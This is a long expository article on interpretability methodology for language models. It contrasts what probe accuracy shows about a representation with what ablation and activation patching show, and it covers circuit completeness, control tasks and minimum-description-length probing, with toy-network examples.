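# Selectivity and Completeness: What High Probe Accuracy Shows About a Language Model's Representations

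## Probes, interventions and the two questions they answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property might be the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the part of speech of a word, or whether a statement is true. Probes are among the most widely used tools in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and they often score very well. A high score means that a classifier can predict the property from the model's internal numbers. Testing whether the model would behave differently without those numbers takes a different kind of experiment.

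Here, selectivity means that a representation predicts a given property, and completeness means that nullifying the representation damages the behaviour that should depend on that property. Other authors use both words differently. A representation can have either one without the other, which can be proved using a network with only two or three internal values.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so in "The keys to the cabinet" the vector at "cabinet" can come to reflect that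 "keys" is plural. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention and MLP blocks add their outputs to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. Setting aside a rescaling step, the activation after layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of ten attention blocks and ten MLPs. This running total is usually called the residual stream. It matters for probing because whatever an early layer adds stays in the total until a later layer cancels it, even if no later computation depends on it.

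*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) usefully divides the model in two at the activation h. The upstream part computes h from the text, and the downstream part computes the output from h.

An activation h made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. Each coordinate is a neuron. A direction is a fixed set of weights w, one per coordinate, and the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d measures how far the activation extends along it. A neuron is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Several directions span a subspace, which contains all their weighted combinations.

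The main reason to study directions rather than neurons, which are easier to list, is that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which would make its separate roles hard to disentangle. A direction that mixes many neurons can track one concept more cleanly. The idea that concepts lie along directions is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list a number of counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

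### Training a probe

A linear probe is a direction together with a threshold. For a yes-or-no property it has the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the property holds. The probe's answer is yes when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when w·h + b is positive.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of labelled texts and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. The model's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits w and b to some of the saved activations by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is largest for confident wrong predictions, and tests the probe on the rest. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, fits its probes on 70% of the examples, tests them on the other 30%, and averages over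 five random seeds. Testing on held-out examples matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set. If the two answers are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take a reading without disturbing the network. They probed image classifiers. In one of these, ResNet-50, probe error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The later layers rearrange information about the image so that a linear classifier can separate the categories, but they cannot add information that the earlier layers lacked. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is to a particular kind of classifier.

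The same work also reports probe results for a small handwritten-digit recognition network before any training. The random layers alone reduced probe error from 8% to 2%, so a probe could recognise digits from the activations of a network that had not learned to do so.

### Changing activations

Researchers test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by altering it and observing the output. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls this causal probing, in contrast to the diagnostic probing of frozen representations. The experimenter runs the model on a text, overwrites a chosen component of the activations, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Methods differ in what they replace the component with.

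Zero ablation replaces a component's value with zeros. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues point out that a neuron's ordinary value may be far from zero, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike any they normally get. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average over many texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes that average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Mean ablation keeps the model closer to its normal range but removes less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it deletes the information that varies across the texts and preserves what stays constant.

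Activation patching takes the replacement from one other text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one MLP layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting the output of the same MLP layer with the saved one.
3. Record how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
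4. Repeat for every other layer of interest.

Both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, so the patch changes only which landmark it is. Zeroing the same MLP output would remove the information about language, topic and landmark together, and a drop in performance could come from losing any of the three.

The indirect effect puts a number on the result. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the probability of "Rome". For a given text,

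indirect effect = m(component at its natural value v) − m(component set to another value v′).

Mueller and colleagues use this sign in their definition, so the effect is positive when the intervention lowers m. The opposite sign is also common. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reverses the procedure by starting with a corrupted prompt, restoring one activation from the clean run, and measuring how much performance returns.

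If a researcher patches an entire layer at every position, the output becomes the output for the other text, because everything the model computes passes through that layer. Informative experiments therefore change only part of the activation, such as a neuron, an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) or a direction.

### A network small enough to check by hand

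Let z be a property that is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, for example +1 for plural and −1 for singular. A network whose task is to output z computes two internal values, h1 = z and h2 = z. It outputs sign(h2), which is +1 when h2 is positive or 0 and −1 when h2 is negative. If h2 were always 0, the network would always output +1 and be right half of the time.

A probe on h1 with any positive weight and b = 0 scores 100%. Setting h1 to zero leaves the model's accuracy at 100%, because the output does not depend on h1. A probe on h2 also scores 100%, but zeroing h2 drops the model's accuracy to 50%. With accuracy as the measure m, the indirect effect of zeroing is 0 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. Patching h2 with its value from an input with the opposite z reverses every answer, so the indirect effect is 1. Probe accuracy could not have shown that the output depends on h2 but not on h1.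 In a real model, the counterpart of h1 would be information in the residual stream that an early layer computed and no later layer uses.

Suppose instead that the last step is sign(h1 + h2). Zeroing h1 changes the sum from 2z to z, which has the same sign, so accuracy stays the same. Zeroing only h2 has the same result. Zeroing both drops accuracy to 50%. A researcher who tested the two values one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither, when it needs at least one.

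Heimersheim and Nanda describe such arrangements as OR gates, and real models contain them. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, a language model should continue with "Mary". When researchers disable an attention head that normally supplies the name, a backup head makes up for much of the loss. The compensation tends to be partial, about 70% of the lost contribution in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so a graded measure still detects a change. In the toy network, if we measure the margin z·(h1 + h2) instead of accuracy, it falls from 2 to 1 when we zero h1 and to 0 when we zero both values. Patching h1 with its opposite value also exposes the dependence, because the two values then cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. A finding that nothing changed is therefore specific to the intervention and the measure used.

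Now add a constant, h3 = 1, and let the output be sign(h3·h2). A probe on h3 cannot beat 50%, because h3 is the same on every input. Yet zeroing h3 makes the product 0 and ruins the output. Here the choice of ablation decides the result. The mean of h3 is 1, so mean ablation leaves it untouched and accuracy stays at 100%. (For h1 and h2 the mean is 0, and the two ablations agree.)

A small variation of this case shows that the result does not depend on zero ablation. Suppose c is a coin flip, +1 or −1 regardless of z. The network holds c in one place and c·z in another, and its output is the sign of their product. Since c² = 1, the output is always z. A probe on c alone predicts z with 50% accuracy, but zero ablation of c, mean ablation and patching from a random input each reduce the network's accuracy to 50%.

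Cases in real models are less clear-cut. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make "is" less likely relative to "are", even though the neuron carries no general information about grammatical number.

Only one case is missing, and a further coin flip h4 that no later step depends on will supply it.

| | Zeroing it damages the output | Zeroing it changes nothing |
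|---|---|---|
| **It predicts z** | h2, with output sign(h2) | h1, with output sign(h2); h1 or h2 alone, with output sign(h1 + h2) |
| **It does not predict z** | h3, with output sign(h3·h2) | h4, in any of these networks |

### Why neither answer implies the other

A probe's accuracy depends on how the activations relate to the labels, which the upstream half of the model fixes completely. Replacing the downstream half with any other function, even one that always outputs +1, would not change the probe's accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this difficulty to the two-step procedure, in which the original model's task plays no further part once the researcher has saved the activations. The effect of an ablation, by contrast, depends on what the downstream half does with the altered value. With a metric for the output, a researcher can measure this effect without labelling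 any texts for the property.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* states that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role, and many researchers would agree. The value h1 shows that it is not sufficient, since h1 predicts z but has no causal role. However, decodability is not always necessary. The components h3 and c both have causal roles without predicting z. Even the property itself can have a causal role without being decodable by a linear probe. The pair c and c·z determines z completely and the network relies on it, but no linear boundary separates the four possible cases correctly.

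The toy network is also easier to interpret than a real one because h2 carries only z. An activation in a language model carries many properties at once, so even if a component predicts a property and nullifying it does damage, the damage may have another cause. Harding considers BERT, an older language model, choosing between "wave" and "waves" for the gap in "The man with the children … at us". Suppose that an intervention removes the information about grammatical number and the model no longer prefers "waves". This would not prove that the model relied on number if the intervention also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, since that could equally explain the lost preference.

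## How selectivity and completeness are defined, and by whom

Let R be any part of a model's activations, such as a neuron, a direction or the whole activation at one layer, and let z be a property of the text. R is selective for z if a probe trained on R predicts z on held-out texts better than the best guess that ignores R. R is complete for z if nullifying R worsens a behaviour that should depend on z. With m as a measure of that behaviour, the criteria are

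selectivity: accuracy of a probe on R − accuracy of the best guess without R > 0

completeness: m(R at its natural value) − m(R nullified) > 0

The difference in m is the indirect effect of nullifying R. Both criteria are matters of degree and depend on choices, such as the type of probe. In the coin-flip network, a linear probe cannot read z from the pair c and c·z, but a probe that multiplies the two values reads it perfectly. Completeness depends on how the researcher nullifies R and on which behaviour "should" depend on z. The choice between "is" and "are" is an obvious candidate for grammatical number, but there is no equally simple candidate for the truth of a statement.

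Both names can be misleading. In everyday English, a selective response is a response to only one thing, but here a neuron can be selective for several properties at once, including some that merely accompany the one it tracks. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a neural response to colour, which a researcher could mistake for a representation of ripeness if the analysis leaves out relevant features. A complete representation need not contain everything the model has computed about z. In the toy network with output sign(h2), h2 is complete even though h1 holds another copy of z.

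### Where the pair comes from

The distinction predates the terms "selectivity" and "completeness". *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) with showing that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) with removing information to separate what can be decoded from what is used. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues concluded that ordinary probe performance does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

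The closest match to the paired criteria is perhaps in philosophy of science. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) holds that a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating the part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For instance, a unit would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added numbers and the network could no longer solve common addition problems without it.

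Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger, two interpretability researchers, do not appear to have defined selectivity and completeness as a pair in this sense, but each has co-written a paper that draws a version of the distinction under other names. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a concept's decodability from the change in output that results from perturbing the decoded concept, and they warn against using decodability to justify claims about control. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt conditions for representation that include both carrying information and being used.

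Their other work is mostly about causal analysis. Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, describe activation patching, steering, concept erasure and several other methods all in terms of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network does under interventions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of four tasks and five models that favours methods for recovering causal pathways or specific causal variables.

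### The four criteria in Mueller's survey

The survey of causal mediators by Mueller and colleagues, which appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, does use the word "selectivity". A mediator is a component through which the input affects the output. The survey proposes that a good one should strike the best available balance between four criteria:

- sparsity, using as little of the model as possible
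- generality, explaining the widest range of data
- selectivity, accounting for the behaviour under study and for little besides
- faithfulness, staying true to the original model.

In the survey, selectivity is therefore a property of causal explanations, and it requires that a component affect only the behaviour being explained. Suppose a direction encodes both the number and the tense of a verb, and patching it changes both in the output. A probe can read number from the direction, so it is selective for number in the sense used here. But it fails the survey's criterion as an explanation of number agreement, because it also affects tense. Conversely, h3 is constant, so a probe cannot predict z from it, but in a larger network it might affect only the answers about z.

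Mueller and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure this kind of selectivity because they assume that a faithful and sparse explanation will also be selective. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that features that look separate have separate effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. They steered with individual features and recorded which concepts changed in the output. Some features affected only one concept, but the average scores were low because many features affected several concepts, often the same ones as other features. The correlations alone had not suggested that this interference was likely.

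The survey's four criteria do not include completeness. The closest is faithfulness, but the two can differ when components are redundant. In the toy network with output sign(h1 + h2), an explanation that keeps h1 and ablates h2 reproduces every answer, so it is faithful. But h1 is not complete, because nullifying it in the intact network does not make the behaviour worse. The survey also defines a stricter form of faithfulness, counterfactual faithfulness, which requires that an intervention change the output in the way a hypothesis predicts, whereas completeness requires only that the behaviour get worse.

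### Rival uses of the two words

Other papers use these words for different things. Hewitt and Liang (2019) use "selectivity" for a score that compares a probe's accuracy on real and arbitrary labels. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024) applies both words to interventions, and *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applies "completeness" to circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a task. "Completeness" could also mean that each concept has exactly one feature, although *From Isolation to Entanglement* calls this "independence".

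| Term | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Control-task selectivity | A probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels | Hewitt and Liang; *Understanding AI from the Inside* |
| Intervention selectivity | How little an intervention changes properties it did not target | *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* |
| Intervention completeness | How thoroughly an intervention changes the targeted property in the activations | *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* |
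| Circuit completeness | Whether a circuit includes everything the model uses for a task | *Bigram Subnetworks* |
| Completeness as "one concept, one feature" | Whether only one feature influences a given concept | *From Isolation to Entanglement*, as "independence" |

The uses of "completeness" are the easiest to confuse. An intervention could remove every trace of a property from a layer, and so have perfect intervention completeness, without affecting the output. The layer's representation of the property would then be incomplete in the sense used here.

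### Circuit completeness

The standard test of circuit completeness comes from research on how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, processes the John-and-Mary sentences. Let M be the set of all the model's components and C the proposed circuit. F(C) is the model's average performance after a researcher ablates everything outside C. For these sentences, performance is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name.

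A circuit C can be faithful, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, and still be incomplete if M contains redundant parts. Suppose M consists of two separate circuits, C1 and C2, and either can do the task alone. Let F be 1 if at least one of them is intact and 0 otherwise. Then F(C1) = F(M) = 1, so C1 is perfectly faithful although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

Circuit completeness requires that C and M stay similar when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

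|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. To show that C1 is incomplete, take K to be the whole of C1. Nothing remains of the proposed circuit, so F(C1 without K) = 0. The model still has C2, so F(M without K) = 1, and the incompleteness score is 1. If the researcher proposes C1 and C2 together, the circuit and the model always have the same components left, and every score is 0.

A circuit with only 20 components has more than a million subsets, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. The researchers working on GPT-2 small tried random subsets, whole groups of attention heads with the same role, and subsets built one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The full model's performance was 3.56, and their circuit achieved 87% of that. Random subsets and whole groups gave small incompleteness scores, but the targeted search found scores as high as 3.09, also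 about 87% of the model's performance. The circuit was thus faithful but, in the worst cases, far from complete. A simpler circuit without the backup heads fell only 0.1 short of the full model, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

*Bigram Subnetworks* defines a complete circuit as one that contains every parameter relevant to a behaviour. A parameter is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. A backup mechanism therefore belongs in the circuit even if damaging it has no effect while the main mechanism works.

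Ablating a complete circuit should remove the behaviour, but a representation can be complete without being a complete circuit. If component A computes a value and component B passes it on, ablating B alone removes the behaviour, even though a circuit of only B is incomplete because it lacks A.

### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding's starting point is that researchers often explain a model's behaviour by what it represents. In one of her invented examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Assessing this explanation requires some account of what it is for BERT to represent a part of speech. Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

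1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The Information condition holds if some probe succeeds, meaning that its average loss on held-out examples falls below a threshold. This is selectivity with success measured by held-out loss.

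Testing Use is harder because nobody knows how the downstream part of the model reads the property. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for it. An intervention a on the activation h removes information only if it makes every successful and plausible stand-in g less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probe gives every answer the same probability. For example, if the downstream part is linear, only linear probes are plausible stand-ins, but Harding leaves open which probes qualify in general. The intervention must also leave the activation otherwise unchanged. If it meets these requirements and the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information.

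Use is stricter than completeness. It requires Information, so the constant h3 cannot satisfy it, even though h3 is complete. It also requires that the damage come from losing the property itself and not from a side effect of the intervention. In Harding's example of BERT and grammatical number, such a side effect could cause the damage.

The possibility of misrepresentation matters because representations are supposed to explain failures as well as successes. If BERT rejects the waltz sentence because it has marked "waltzes" as a verb, changing the mark to "noun" should make BERT accept it. Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

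Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the conditions to a task with two pairs of objects, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm computes B1, which is 1 if the shapes match and 0 otherwise, and B2, which is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 otherwise. It answers yes when B1 = B2. B2 carries information about the faces, and the answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents their expressions as different and the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

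In a trained network, it can be less clear what counts as an error. Suppose one pair of different faces puts the network into the state it normally enters for matching faces. We could say that the network follows the simple algorithm and misrepresents this pair. Or we could say that it correctly follows a more complicated algorithm that treats this pair as an exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler description that fits the network less exactly.

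### Four standards for belief

Truth is a harder property than grammatical number. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a representation of truth belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone cannot be enough, because on any usable set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

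Coherence requires the answers to be roughly consistent with one another. They should not change when somebody rephrases a statement, and they should stay consistent for combinations such as "A and B". A researcher can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is certainly either even or odd. But many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being true in some imaginary world.

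Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement partly on practical grounds, since a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they do not know.

Use requires that the representation guide the model's output as a belief would. In one illustration, a model says that an umbrella is the best thing to take out in the rain. A researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

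Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's Information condition, and their use condition is similar to hers. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because any representation of truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in her account.

It is hard to test Use for beliefs because they can affect behaviour in many ways. If a model represents "people" as singular, it should become more likely to continue with "is". But true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, and the two would produce different text. Completeness has the same problem, because it is hard to say which behaviour should get worse without knowing how the model uses a belief.

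### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues classify such evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Associational claims are about which things occur together, interventional claims are about the effects of making a change, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Their example is a model's refusal to answer certain requests.

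| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations induce refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
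| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other inputs |

Selectivity is a claim about association, and completeness is a claim about intervention. A probe for refusal might succeed because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the decision to refuse. Ablating the probed activations can help show whether they affect refusal, but not whether they are the only route to it.

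Individual prompts can also respond differently from the average. Ablating R might lower refusal from 80% to 60% overall while causing some prompts to switch from compliance to refusal. With a frozen model, a researcher can check the effect on any one prompt by rerunning it with the changed activation. It is still difficult to establish that the change altered the intended concept and nothing else.

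### Should "representation" require use?

Joshi and colleagues hold that decodability alone is not enough to say that a model represents refusal, and many philosophers and neuroscientists would agree. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that a system may not represent information merely by formatting it so that it could be decoded. Information that never reaches another part of the system plays no part in producing behaviour, so it does not help explain that behaviour. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* similarly describes a brain area that receives spillover activity from elsewhere. This activity may be related to a stimulus, but the area has no role in processing the stimulus. The value h1 in the toy network is in the same position.

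Requiring some kind of use also helps to make sense of error. *Use and usability* supposes, for the sake of argument, that objects resembling faces cause the same activity in the brain's fusiform face area as real faces. If correlation were all that mattered, we could say that the activity stands for both faces and face-like objects and is correct in both cases. The response to face-like objects counts as a mistake only if we assume that the system's task is to detect faces.

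On the other hand, use is difficult to rule out. Suppose a researcher required that a component be used before saying it represents z. If they tested h1 and h2 one at a time in the network with output sign(h1 + h2), they would wrongly conclude that neither represents z. The choice of task can also hide use. A model might encode that a text is in French but use this information only when asked to translate. If the experiment involves a different task, the information will look unused.

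A weaker requirement would avoid some of these difficulties. *Use and usability* discusses availability, which means that a state can influence other parts of the system, whether or not it does so in a given experiment. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that exploiting the information enable robust behaviour related to the property. It says "enable" rather than "guarantee" because the effect of a representation also depends on the surrounding algorithm and context.

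Harding notes that machine-learning researchers commonly call any internal state a representation, without implying that the state carries information or that the model uses it. The case for requiring use seems strong to the extent that "represents" is meant to explain why the model did something. The looser sense is safer for describing experiments, because it lets a researcher report that a representation predicts a property even when evidence that the model uses it is negative or missing.

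## Evidence from decoding: what probe accuracy rules in and out

A representation is selective for a property if a probe can predict the property from the activations better than the best guess made without them. This standard is easy to meet, and even untrained networks meet it on many tasks. A probe with enough weights can memorise an answer for every word, and the answer can often be predicted from the text before the model processes it. Researchers developed most of the controls for these problems in 2019 and 2020, when they were mainly studying grammar in BERT and in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Since 2025, they have adapted the controls to newer models and added stricter tests.

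### Probes that learn the task themselves

Most English words have one usual part of speech. A probe could therefore tag them well by working out which word an activation comes from and looking up a memorised tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get this way:

1. Start with a real task, here tagging each word of a standard corpus with one of 45 parts of speech.
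2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. "The" might become a plural noun.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and test it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the control-task selectivity.

Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by identifying the word and recalling its tag. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

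| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity seems to go almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain large probes, but it did not help.

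The control task also changed how one might compare layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower there, at 26.0 against 31.4. Perhaps accuracy is higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

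The probe with the highest control-task selectivity is not always the best choice. In a task that required finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. Despite its lower selectivity, the larger probe probably extracted some information about sentence structure that the simple one could not.

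Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Control-task selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. A probe can recall the tag for "love" only if the activation reveals that the word is "love", so the control score depends on the activations too. The paper's own method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it was the least likely to learn the task by itself.

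Subtracting the control score can also produce selectivity values that are hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks control-task selectivity over a model's training. For tasks about short word sequences, it scores probes by R², the share of variance they explain, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. No test sequence occurred in the training set, so the control probes could not rely on memorized sequences and scored below zero. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two tasks about grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative throughout training but rose steadily. The trend is easier to interpret than the level because the control scores barely changed.

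A control needs to match the shortcut that a probe might take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. With LLaMA 3.1 8B the average AUROC margin was 0.284, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.263. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and chance is 0.5. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not suit its experiments on counting characters, where memorised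 word labels are not a concern.

### Information that was already in the text

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic problem. Let T be a word's part of speech, S the sentence and R the activations that BERT computes from it. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T. Processing can lose information but never create it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Since BERT computes R from S,

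I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. This is a mild assumption, because activations are long lists of real numbers and exact coincidences should almost never happen. It means that S could in principle be recomputed from R, so the inequality holds in the other direction as well:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe. The argument doesn't depend on what BERT has learned, so it applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as that network gives different sentences different activations.

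On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that reads the representation. If H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers should then use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is. Pimentel and colleagues doubt that probing for information in this sense makes much sense at all.

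They suggest instead measuring how much BERT adds to a simple baseline. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. On labelling grammatical dependencies, where context matters more, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

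In Turkish, fastText appeared to carry 0.13 bits more information about part of speech than BERT. Perfect probes could not give this result, because BERT's activation determines which word it comes from and therefore the word's fastText vector. The real probes had only about 38,000 training words and could not find all the information. This result supports the standard reply to the argument, that the important question is how easily a probe can extract the information. The coin-flip network also supports this reply, because its two values determine z but a linear probe cannot read z from them. Pimentel and colleagues accept the reply and recommend that future work measure ease of extraction, though they considered it difficult to define.

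### Measuring how easily a probe can read a property

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she needs to send so that Bob can reconstruct the labels. If the activations are organised around the property, a short message is enough.

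In the online version of this code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she and Bob know nothing, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. With t₁ labels in the first block and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

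L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1).

Two probes can reach the same final accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no labels but learn at different rates. Suppose the first guesses on the first 10 labels and then gives every right answer probability 0.99, while the second guesses on the first 500 and then does equally well. Encoding the labels takes about 24 bits with the first probe (10 + 990 × 0.0145) and about 507 with the second.

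The variational version instead has Alice send the probe itself, followed by whatever the probe fails to predict. Weights that do not need a precise value are cheap to send, so the length reflects how complicated the probe has to be. Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two large hidden layers. These are the results for the variational code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
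|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbits | 267 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbits | 470 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbits | 612 kbits |

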